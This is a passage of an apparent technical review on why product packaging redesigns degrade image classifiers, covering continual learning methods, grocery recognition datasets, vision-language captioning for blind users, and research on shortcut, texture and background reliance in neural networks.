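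The simplest method, nearest class mean, stores the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and updates it when new photographs arrive. It assigns a photograph to the class whose average is closest in direction to the photograph's embedding. This can fail when a class contains two very different designs, because the average may lie between them and close to neither.

A method called FeCAM also stores a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how the embeddings spread around the average. It measures the distance from an embedding $z$ to a class as

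$$d_c(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)}$$

Dividing by the spread makes a difference count for less in directions where the class already varies a lot. If the laptops so far have ranged from thick to thin, another change in thickness adds little to the distance.

| Method | What it keeps | Numbers stored | Average accuracy with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | one average per class | 82,000 | 92.6% |
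| FeCAM, shared | averages and one covariance matrix | 672,000 | 92.7% |
| FeCAM, per class | averages and a matrix for every class | 63 million | 94.3% |
| RanPAC | class statistics in a larger embedding space | 108 million | 94.8% |
| Replay | 20 photographs per class and period | 1.6 billion | 93.4% |
| Accumulate | all training photographs so far | 16 billion | 94.1% |

On average, RanPAC slightly beat a linear probe refitted on every photograph so far, and it used less than a hundredth of the storage. But the averages combine performance on periods the model had already trained on with performance on later ones. The researchers tested the model on all five periods after each of the five steps, so 10 of the 25 combinations involve later periods.

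The continual learning methods reduced the losses on past periods but not on future ones. A summary of the laptops of 2008 and 2011 contains no information about those of 2020. Continual learning can therefore stop an update from damaging accuracy on the old design, but someone still has to collect photographs of the new one.

Pégeot and colleagues also looked for a way to tell which classes need new photographs without training a classifier first. They compared the embeddings of a class in two periods and computed how far apart the two sets were. One of their four measures, the Fréchet distance, is

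$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term of the distance grows as the average moves, and the second grows as the spread changes. Larger distances generally went with larger losses of accuracy, and the distance was greatest for the two topics that lost the most accuracy. The distance also grew with the number of years between the periods.

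This distance could help an operator decide where to spend a photography budget, but the operator would first need some photographs from the new period, sorted by class. The published comparison also averages over whole topics, so it doesn't show how well the distance would identify one redesigned product among hundreds.

### Why packaged goods are harder

The classes in VCT-107 are broad, so a classifier only has to label cars as cars, however much their designs change. A shop's classifier has to identify the SKU, and its most likely error is choosing another product from the same brand.

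Peng, Xiao and Li (2020), in *RP2K*, describe why products on shop shelves are hard to recognise. They sent people to photograph shelves in 500 shops in ten cities, and cut the photographs into 384,311 pictures of single items, covering 2,388 SKUs. Two sizes of the same drink may look identical, because an item's size in the picture also depends on its distance from the camera. Flavours often differ only in small details of the label. The camera angle also varies, since some products stand at eye level and others near the floor.

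A standard network, ResNet-34, named the right SKU for 95.2% of the test pictures. For liquors, its first guess was right only 77.0% of the time, although the right SKU was among its first five guesses 96.4% of the time. Peng and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to similar packaging and fewer training pictures, and accuracy did tend to be lower for SKUs with few pictures.

API-Net, a method designed for classes that look alike, did much better on liquors, at 96.5%. The paper also lists its accuracy as 54.3% on dairy products and 95.3% overall, but at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Dairy products make up more than a fifth of the pictures, so the overall figure could not exceed 90% even with a perfect score on everything else.

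Catalogue pictures are a further problem because manufacturers typically photograph a product from the front, in good light and on a plain background, whereas on a shelf it stands at an angle among other products. Peng and colleagues criticise earlier datasets for relying on laboratory or web pictures, so they collected theirs in real shops. They did not measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained on catalogue pictures and then used on shelves.

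Redesigns can make look-alike products harder to tell apart. Suppose a brand sells mint shampoo with a green label and coconut shampoo with a white one, and then gives the mint shampoo a white label too. A classifier that relied on the colour will now classify the mint shampoo as coconut, possibly with high confidence. The change would do no harm if both products belonged to one broad class, such as "shampoo".

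The 95.2% accuracy does not measure performance in such cases. Peng and colleagues set aside a tenth of their pictures for testing and do not report separating them by shop or date. With about 37 items in each shelf photograph, one of two bottles that stood side by side could be in the training set and the other in the test set. Test accuracy fell to 90.4% when the researchers randomly altered the lighting, cropping and perspective of the training pictures, which is consistent with such overlap. They suggest that the original pictures already varied in lighting and camera distortion, so the artificial changes did not make the training pictures more like real ones.

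### Matching a photograph to a description

With a CLIP-type model, a shop can use written descriptions of its products instead of a fixed list of SKUs. Maminta and Atienza (2026), in *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, tested 190 openly available models this way, without training them on the task. They argue that new SKUs and redesigned packages "appear daily", which would make fixed classifiers impractical, but they give no source for that rate.

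The test used 12,944 photographs of 409 SKUs from the GroceryVision Challenge, a competition. The original catalogue entries were often too long for the models, which typically accept no more than 77 tokens, or pieces of words, so Maminta and Atienza used a language model to shorten each entry to visible features such as colour, shape, brand and size. They checked 250 of the shortened entries against the originals and found no invented details.

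For a photograph $v$ and a description $t$, with embeddings $f(v)$ and $g(t)$, the matching score is

$$s(v,t) = \frac{f(v)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(v)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

Sorting the 409 scores ranks the descriptions. *Recall@1* is the share of photographs for which the right description ranks first, and *Recall@5* is the share for which it ranks in the top five. The best model, a large version of SigLIP 2, had a Recall@1 of 0.770 and a Recall@5 of 0.945. For about one photograph in six, the right product was in the top five but not first, much as with the liquors in RP2K.

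Whether 0.770 is good enough depends on the shop. Maminta and Atienza suggest that errors become tolerable above 80% accuracy, which none of the 190 models reached. Peng and colleagues considered even 95% far from practical, because confusing two sizes can mean charging the wrong price. The stricter view seems more reasonable for an unattended checkout, since at 80% one item in five would still be misidentified.

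The choice of training data made a large difference. The table gives Recall@1 for three networks, each trained on three collections of image-text pairs.

| Network (parameters) | CLIP's original 400 million pairs | LAION-2B | DataComp, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (151 million) | 0.403 | 0.481 | 0.521 |
| ViT-B/16 (150 million) | 0.443 | 0.535 | 0.608 |
| ViT-L/14 (428 million) | 0.568 | 0.619 | 0.693 |

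DataComp kept only pairs in which the text matched the picture well. Trained on this data, the 150-million-parameter ViT-B/16 did better than a network nearly three times its size trained on CLIP's original pairs. The datasets' different sizes can't fully explain this result, because LAION-2B is very large and still gave lower scores than DataComp.

Clean data seems to matter most for small networks. On an unfiltered collection called CommonPool, ViT-B/32 had a Recall@1 of only 0.083, while ViT-L/14 reached 0.574. Higher resolution hardly helped. One version of SigLIP 2 scored 0.701 with images 384 pixels wide and 0.700 at 512 pixels. This is surprising if the variants differ mainly in small print, and suggests that these models make little use of the extra detail.

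The comparison uses only front-view photographs and one description per SKU. It doesn't include old and new packaging for the same product, so it can't show whether text matching works better than a fixed classifier after a redesign.

A model may or may not still recognise a product after a redesign. The brand and product names usually stay the same, and a model that responds to them should still find the right description. But the descriptions also mention colour, shape and packaging. If the entry for the mint shampoo still says "green label", the new white label will match it less well. Even a small shift in scores can reverse the order of two similar products. In an invented example, mint scores 0.31 and coconut 0.29 before the change, while mint scores 0.28 and coconut 0.30 after it. The shop could then correct the description, provided somebody noticed that the package had changed.

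### Clear photographs and poor ones

Vision-language models can read a label and name the product without a product catalogue. Many blind people already use them for this, often through phone apps. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people. About two-thirds said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a food label. One participant's app had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

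Garg and colleagues selected 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people, used four models from 2024 and 2025 to caption them, and checked all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "a can of beans" would not count. The table shows accuracy by type of flaw in the photograph.

| Photograph | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
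|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defects | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any defect | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

The first row shows that the two best models had little trouble with packaging itself. But the photographs date from 2020 or earlier, years before the models came out, so pictures of the same packages had plenty of time to spread across the web. The study doesn't include packages launched after training ended, which would be a harder test.

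To separate the effects of different defects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct caption. Blur reduced the odds by 88%, poor framing by 85% and rotation by 80%. The corresponding drops in accuracy are smaller. In the fitted model, blur lowers GPT-4.1's odds from about 38 to 1 down to 4.5 to 1, which means its accuracy falls from 97% to 82%.

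The regression also included two package features visible in the photo. Rounded labels, as on cans and bottles, had no significant effect. Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, reduced the odds of a correct caption by 44%. That effect depends more on which side of the box faced the camera than on the package's design.

Pairs of photographs of the same product give a more direct comparison because the package stays constant. Two blurred, rotated pictures of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, differed mainly by a slight movement of the camera. All four models failed when the edge of the frame cut the "M" in half, and three succeeded when the whole letter was in view. Two of the failed captions named the brand but left out "maximum strength", so the movement affected more than how the models read the logo.

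The result was similar for Honey Nut Cheerios. Llama and Molmo recognised the cereal when its name was visible, but not when the frame cut off most of the text, even though the bee on the box was still visible. GPT and Gemini recognised it in both pictures.

One picture in the study, of a Yoplait yogurt, may show unusual packaging. None of the four models identified the product. GPT's answer described a pink lid with a white ribbon and mentioned breast cancer awareness, but named no brand. Gemini's answer also mentioned the pink and the ribbon, but identified the yogurt as a Godiva chocolate. Llama's answer was Dr Pepper, and Molmo's was a bag of coffee.

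Garg and colleagues present the picture as an example of blur, which could explain the models' failure on its own. The ribbon suggests a special charity edition, so the unfamiliar design may also have confused them. Testing this would require a sharp photograph of the pink pot and an equally blurred photograph of the ordinary one. If the models failed on both blurred pictures but not the sharp one, the ribbon would be irrelevant. If they recognised the ordinary pot despite the blur but not the pink one, the design would be at least part of the cause.

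Redesigns may also cause more errors when the photograph is blurred. Most redesigns keep the product's name, which a model can read in a sharp photograph. Blur often leaves only colour and shape, which redesigns tend to change. A test on sharp pictures alone could therefore make a model look safer than it is for someone whose hand shakes while taking the photograph. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because the visible text mattered so much in the Mucinex and Cheerios pictures.

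### Old package against new

RP2K, the GroceryVision study and the caption study do not show how a redesign affects a classifier's accuracy. Peng and colleagues label each item with its brand, size and flavour, and Garg and colleagues record the product, brand and variety, but neither group records the version of the package. If either collection contains two designs of one SKU, its labels do not distinguish them. Neither paper reports accuracy before and after a redesign.

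The losses of 5.5% to 9.0% in VCT-107 are the closest measurement, but they are hard to apply to a shop. They could be too low, since a shop's classifier has to tell a redesigned package from near-identical products of the same brand. They could also be too high, because they build up over as much as twelve years and include changes in cameras and users. The name printed on a package could also make it easier to recognize than a car or a chair, which usually has none.

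To test directly how a redesign affects accuracy, researchers would photograph the same SKUs in their old and new packages, in the same shops and with the same cameras. They would also photograph products whose packages hadn't changed, on the same dates, to measure how much accuracy changes for other reasons. They should count confusions between products of the same brand separately from other errors, because a shop is least likely to notice them. Unless a vendor publishes such a comparison, any claim that its system is immune to rebrands is untested.

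## Why does training favour cues that a new design removes?

A redesign makes a classifier less accurate only if the classifier relied on something the designer changed. Training makes such reliance likely because it reduces the average loss on the training photographs. It therefore gives weight to any cue that lowers this loss, even one that a later design may remove.

### Two products and a package colour

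Suppose the two products, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, appear equally often. The classifier measures two features of each photograph. One is a *core feature*, a property that still predicts the label after the shift, such as the shape of the printed name. Its value $x_c$ comes from $N(y, 1)$, a bell curve with mean $y$ and variance 1. The other is the package's colour, whose value $x_s$ comes independently from $N(2y, 1)$. Colour separates the products better, because its two averages are four units apart instead of two.

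The classifier computes a score $s = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and outputs $+1$ if the score is positive. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-ys})$. Suppose the classifier has so far used only the core feature, so $w_s = 0$. The slope of the average loss with respect to the colour weight is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{-ys})\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y\,x_s}{1+e^{ys}}\right] = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{ys}}\right]$$

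The fraction on the right is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It is never zero, so the slope is negative and adding a little weight on colour lowers the loss. The 2 is the average of $y\,x_s$. A cue with an average of 0.01 would also get some weight, but much less. The formula does not depend on whether the colours will stay the same next year.

The best weights follow from the bell curves. If a cue has mean $m$ for one product and $-m$ for the other, with variance 1, then observing the value $x$ multiplies the odds by $e^{2mx}$. The two cues are independent for each product, so their logarithms add up:

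$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1 \mid x_c, x_s)}{P(y=-1 \mid x_c, x_s)} = 2x_c + 4x_s$$

These weights minimise the average loss. The predicted label depends only on their ratio, 1 to 2, so take $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 2$. Then $ys$ has mean $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ and variance $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The classifier is right when $ys$ is positive, which happens with probability $\Phi(5/\sqrt{5})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A redesign changes the mean of $ys$ but not its variance.

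| Situation | Mean of colour | Mean of $ys$ | Accuracy with both cues | Accuracy with the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | $2y$ | 5 | $\Phi(2.24)$ = 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Colour becomes uninformative | 0 | 1 | $\Phi(0.45)$ = 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Each product takes the other's colour | $-2y$ | −3 | $\Phi(-1.34)$ = 9.0% | 84.1% |

Before the redesign, a classifier that ignored colour would make about twelve times as many errors as one that used it (15.9% versus 1.3%). An engineer who compared the two on a test set from the same source would choose the one that uses colour, and on that evidence the choice is correct. More photographs of the old packages would not change the choice, since the weights are already the best possible for those packages.

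When colour becomes uninformative, accuracy falls below 84.1% because the classifier still gives colour double weight, even though it is now noise. When the colours swap, the classifier also makes errors with high confidence. For a typical photograph, the log-odds are $2 \times 1 + 4 \times (-2) = -6$, so the wrong label gets a probability of 99.8%.

A full swap of colours is rare, but a redesign can easily bring one product's colour closer to another's, as when the mint shampoo got a white label. If only the mint bottle changes, the classifier correctly identifies 9.0% of mint images and 98.7% of coconut images.

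### When the core feature would be enough

In this example, colour supplies information that the core feature lacks. A legible product name is enough to identify a product, so a network that can read the name could ignore colour. Several experiments suggest that the network may still rely on colour.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a small network trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when position no longer predicted shape. Position, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each be used to tell the training pictures apart, and nothing in the pictures marked shape as the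 intended cue.

Geirhos and colleagues call this *shortcut learning*. Their article is mainly a review, and a convolutional network could not have used this particular shortcut, because its design makes it largely insensitive to position. But shortcut learning has also happened with real images. A network for detecting pneumonia on X-rays learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Its accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from other hospitals.

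The review also suggests that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. The slope is proportional to the probability of the wrong label, so once colour has brought that probability close to zero, the network has little to gain from learning the name.

The cue a network learns first therefore matters a great deal. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They made each image by joining two small pictures, a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart. The network GoogLeNet got 95.4% right when it had to use the vehicles alone.

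Four standard networks, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, learned the combined task perfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced the vehicles at random, the networks' answers did not change, but replacing the digits at random reduced performance to chance. The networks had learned nothing useful about cars and trucks, although they were capable of doing so.

Networks can even rely on a simple cue when complex ones are more accurate. In another test, which used lists of numbers instead of images, one simple cue was 95% accurate and several complex cues were 100% accurate. Networks trained on the complex cues alone reached 100% accuracy, but those trained with all the cues used only the simple one and stayed at about 95%.

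Shah and colleagues used images that each combine two unrelated pictures, unlike shop photographs, and they only conjecture that their results apply more widely. Even on their data the outcome isn't inevitable, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to make networks use the vehicles too. But *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides some evidence from more natural images. It found that texture-recognition networks often relied on a few coarse patterns, although the many finer ones predicted the label better.

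Classifiers may rely on a package's colour because colour is an easy cue to learn. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on computer-drawn shapes whose colour, size, outline and orientation all predicted the label equally well. When the cues later conflicted, the networks followed colour almost every time. Two of the three network architectures had learned nothing about the other cues, and the third, a small ResNet, had learned a little. No single cue dominated as much on photographs of faces, so networks probably rely on colour less for packages than they did for the drawn shapes.

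The area a cue covers also matters. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used two bell-curve features much like those in the worked example and measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible rule would. Linear models stayed close to that rule. Networks with a single layer of non-linear units relied too heavily on whichever feature had the larger scale, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

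They then turned the features into images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger object, even when its colour predicted the label less accurately than the smaller object's. On many packages, the background colour covers far more of the picture than the product name does. If the same effect occurs there, a network would give colour even more than the double weight it had in the example.

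More data can help, but only if the simple cue identifies the product less reliably than the complex one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, which means minimising the length of a rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour rule takes 100 bits and needs 0.30 bits of correction per photograph, while a rule based on the product's name takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05. The name rule has the shorter total after $900/0.25 = 3{,}600$ photographs. In tests on partly artificial data, networks did move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew. But if colour identifies the product as well as the name does, the two rules need equal correction, and the name rule's total stays longer however many photographs are added.

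### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the training data contains exceptions that should make it less useful. If some photographs show a product in another colour, for example, colour no longer predicts the product perfectly, but the name still does. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found two reasons why a classifier can still use the shortcut in such a case. They deliberately excluded the cause in the two-product example, a core feature too noisy to identify the product on its own.

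One reason is the imbalance between typical and exceptional photographs, called a *statistical skew*. Suppose the core feature always equals the label $y = \pm 1$, while colour equals $y$ in a share $p$ of the photographs and $-y$ in the rest. If training starts with both weights at zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of its feature times the label. This average is 1 for the core feature and $2p - 1$ for colour. With $p = 0.9$, colour gets 80% as much weight as the core feature after this step.

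Later steps reduce the relative influence of colour very slowly, because the loss is already small, and so are the adjustments. That influence shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million would only halve it.

To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced training set in which the shortcut was useless, then copied the typical images until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Although the copies added no new information, networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut, both with handwritten digits and with small colour photographs that had an added coloured line.

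The other reason, a *geometric skew*, arises from how hard the images are to separate. With enough training, a linear classifier approaches the rule that uses the smallest possible weights to keep every training image at least a set distance from the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues found that larger training sets require larger weights, and they suspect this is because larger sets contain more difficult images. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using colour for the many typical photographs and putting only enough weight on the core feature to handle the few exceptions.

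Let $r$ be the size of the core-feature weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the photographs. If colour takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, its weight satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

With $r = 0.04$, the colour weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the colour moves the score by at least 1.2. The photographs closest to the boundary have a margin of only 1, so the classifier mislabels them. As exceptions become more common, $r$ approaches 1 and the colour weight has to approach zero.

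These theorems apply to linear classifiers and a shortcut with two values. The evidence for photographs comes from altered images. When the colour of an added line was correlated with the class in training but not in testing, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10%. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a few were tinted green, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20% when every test photograph was green. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to a less obvious correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. The experiments show that both mechanisms can affect networks, but they do not measure how much either contributes to errors on real packages.

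### Do networks rely on texture instead of shape?

Many redesigns change a bottle's printed surface but keep its shape. They would cause more errors in a classifier that relies on surface patterns than in one that relies on outlines. In the Dollar Street dataset, texture was the factor most associated with mistakes on images from low-income homes.

The best-known evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a 2018 paper on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues. They took 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories, that four standard networks all classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to turn these into 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category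 by clicking one of 16 icons.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

The training data may explain this preference. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches 9 pixels wide reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. Small patches contain so much information about the label that a network can learn to predict it with little use of overall shape. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture stopped predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape over texture 81% of the time, so the texture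 bias is not inherent in the network's design.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict images. The texture often covered the background as well as the object, and it included colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. They also tested twenty people, who this time chose from written words instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy these people and some of the networks kept.

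| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 pieces | Shuffled, 6 × 6 pieces | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3, a small network | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on *local shape*, the outlines of parts, rather than on texture. ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from smoothing, but the shuffle was also the stronger treatment. By the researchers' measures, it left only about 18% of the shape, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might well have reduced accuracy more than smoothing did.

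The comparison with people also supports part of the older claim. When the images were smoothed, people lost 2.1% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5%, about ten times as much. The comparison may even have favoured the networks, because most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence.

Some of the dispute is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted any pattern with uniform statistics as texture, including a picture filled with bottles, which contains plenty of local shape as Burgert and colleagues define it. A network that recognises bottle necks wherever they occur could therefore count as relying on texture in one study and on local shape in the other.

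The original percentages also depend heavily on how the test is set up. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested many ImageNet-trained CNNs on the conflict images. When the networks could choose from all their usual classes, they recognised the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When the list of classes was restricted, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape would account for 16% of the answers that matched either cue in the first case and 40% in the second, although the networks and images were the same. People also agreed much less about the textures than about the shapes, which suggests that they sometimes chose the shape because they could not make out the texture.

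Even allowing for these objections, older CNNs with basic training depend on small-scale detail much more than people do, whether that detail is called texture or local shape. Modern training reduces this dependence, and CLIP comes close to the human results. The evidence does not support the claim that CNNs favour texture by nature, and Geirhos and colleagues' own retraining experiment already counted against it.

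These findings don't establish what networks rely on for packaged goods. In Burgert and colleagues' further tests, networks for satellite images depended more on texture, and most of those for medical images depended on colour. Removing colour had little effect on five collections of everyday photographs, including one of flowers. This is only mildly reassuring, because flower species also differ in shape, whereas two flavours of a shampoo may share the bottle, logo and layout, so colour may be the largest visible difference between them.

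### Why products are a special case

A cat's fur and outline come from its biology, and neither can change quickly. A shampoo's class depends on what it does or which brand sells it, but designers choose how it looks. If the company decides to change the label from green to white, every bottle made afterwards will have a white label.

The old training photographs give no indication of this. Photographs of cows include at least a few on beaches, but if a product has had only one design, every photograph of it shows that design. In Nagarajan and colleagues' terms, there are no exceptions. As the exceptions disappear, $r$ falls to zero and the lower bound on the colour weight rises to 1.

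In the shop, however, the change is usually gradual, because old stock remains on the shelves. Suppose the two products swap colours, and $q$ is the share of photographs that show the new packages. The classifier that uses colour then has an accuracy of about $98.7\% - 89.7\% \times q$, which is better than that of the classifier that ignores colour until $q$ reaches about 16%. If the new colours are uninformative instead of swapped, it remains better until about 46%. A shop that stopped using colour too early would lose accuracy on the stock it has. But if it kept using colour after a swap, overall accuracy could look acceptable for weeks while nearly every new package got the wrong label.

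Which features count as core also depends on what the company changes. If it gives the mint shampoo a new colour, the name is a core feature and the colour is a shortcut. The reverse is true if it renames the brand but keeps the green label, so a classifier that had learned to ignore colour and read the old name would fail.

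## When does background help a classifier, and when does it mislead?

A classifier can use a package's surroundings as well as its colour, shape and printed names. A blurred white bottle is probably a toiletry if it is on a bathroom shelf, but more likely to be food if it is on a kitchen counter. A classifier that ignored the room would make more mistakes on such bottles.

How much the room should count depends on how much the object itself reveals. Suppose the bottle holds either a toiletry or food, and that each kind of bottle looks the same in any room. The odds are then a product of two factors:

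$$\frac{P(\text{toiletry} \mid \text{object, room})}{P(\text{food} \mid \text{object, room})} = \frac{P(\text{object} \mid \text{toiletry})}{P(\text{object} \mid \text{food})} \times \frac{P(\text{toiletry} \mid \text{room})}{P(\text{food} \mid \text{room})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that toiletries outnumber food in bathrooms by 50 to 1. If a photograph taken there shows only a blurred outline, and a food bottle is twice as likely as a toiletry to have that outline, the odds are still 25 to 1 that the object is a toiletry. But if the photograph is sharp and the label reads "ketchup", those details might be 1,000 times as likely on food as on a toiletry, so the odds become 20 to 1 that it is food.

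A context shift changes the second factor. Some families keep their toothbrushes outside the bathroom, and in their homes a classifier that applies the old odds may do worse than one that ignores the room.

### People use context too

Human vision also depends on context, as *The role of context in object recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) explains. In one of its pictures, viewers describe two indistinct blobs on a street as a car and a pedestrian, though the blobs are the same shape, with one rotated by 90 degrees.

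In an experiment by Palmer, people categorised a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing a kitchen counter. They were less accurate when the scene and the object didn't match, as with a kitchen counter and a bass drum. Hollingworth and Henderson argued that such results may reflect a bias in how people respond, and that context doesn't change how they see the object. This distinction matters less for labelling photographs than for theories of vision, because an informed guess is a useful label if it is usually right.

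Oliva and Torralba note that context has its clearest influence when an object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged, which agrees with the odds formula. Using the background is therefore not a fault in itself. The harder question is whether networks also depend on it when the object is in plain view.

### Recombining objects and backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested this by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. Each broad class had 5,045 training and 450 test photographs.

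The new background came from a photograph of the same class as the object, a random class, or the next class on the list. In the last case, the background always matched a wrong class. To make a background-only version, the researchers covered the object with strips of its surroundings.

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40–50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy comes from the object, because the patch covering it can reveal its size. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on backgrounds alone.

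The table shows the accuracy of one network design, ResNet-50, after training on different sets of pictures. The set in the last row has about four times as many photographs of the same nine classes.

| Training pictures | Ordinary photographs | Same-class background | Random background | Next-class background | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
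| Pasted, same-class background | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Pasted, random background | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary, larger set | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 43.6% |

Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which also cause errors, so Xiao and colleagues measured reliance on background by comparing two kinds of pasted picture. Their *background gap* is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random ones. It was 14.3 points for the network in the last row. Across several network designs, it was 13 to 22 points after training on the larger nine-class set and 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet.

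The smaller gap of the ImageNet networks is weak evidence that they cope better with misleading backgrounds. ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 76.3% right with random backgrounds, almost the same as the 75.6% in the table. Its gap was smaller mainly because it benefited less from same-class backgrounds (82.3% right against 89.9%).

Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Splitting nine broad classes into 144 narrow ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training photographs hardly changed it. So a shop that labels individual SKUs shouldn't assume that these finer classes will stop its classifier from relying on the shelf. More accurate ImageNet networks extracted more information from backgrounds, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background was wrong.

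### How often does the background decide the answer?

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network choose the background's class. One background, taken from an insect photograph, led a network to label 52% of the other objects as insects.

The 87.5% is a worst case, and a search over many backgrounds can produce a rate that high even if most of them do no harm. If each of 1,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.2% chance of fooling the network, at least one would succeed for about 86% of objects. Real backgrounds aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. The loss of accuracy with random backgrounds is a better guide to the risk in ordinary use.

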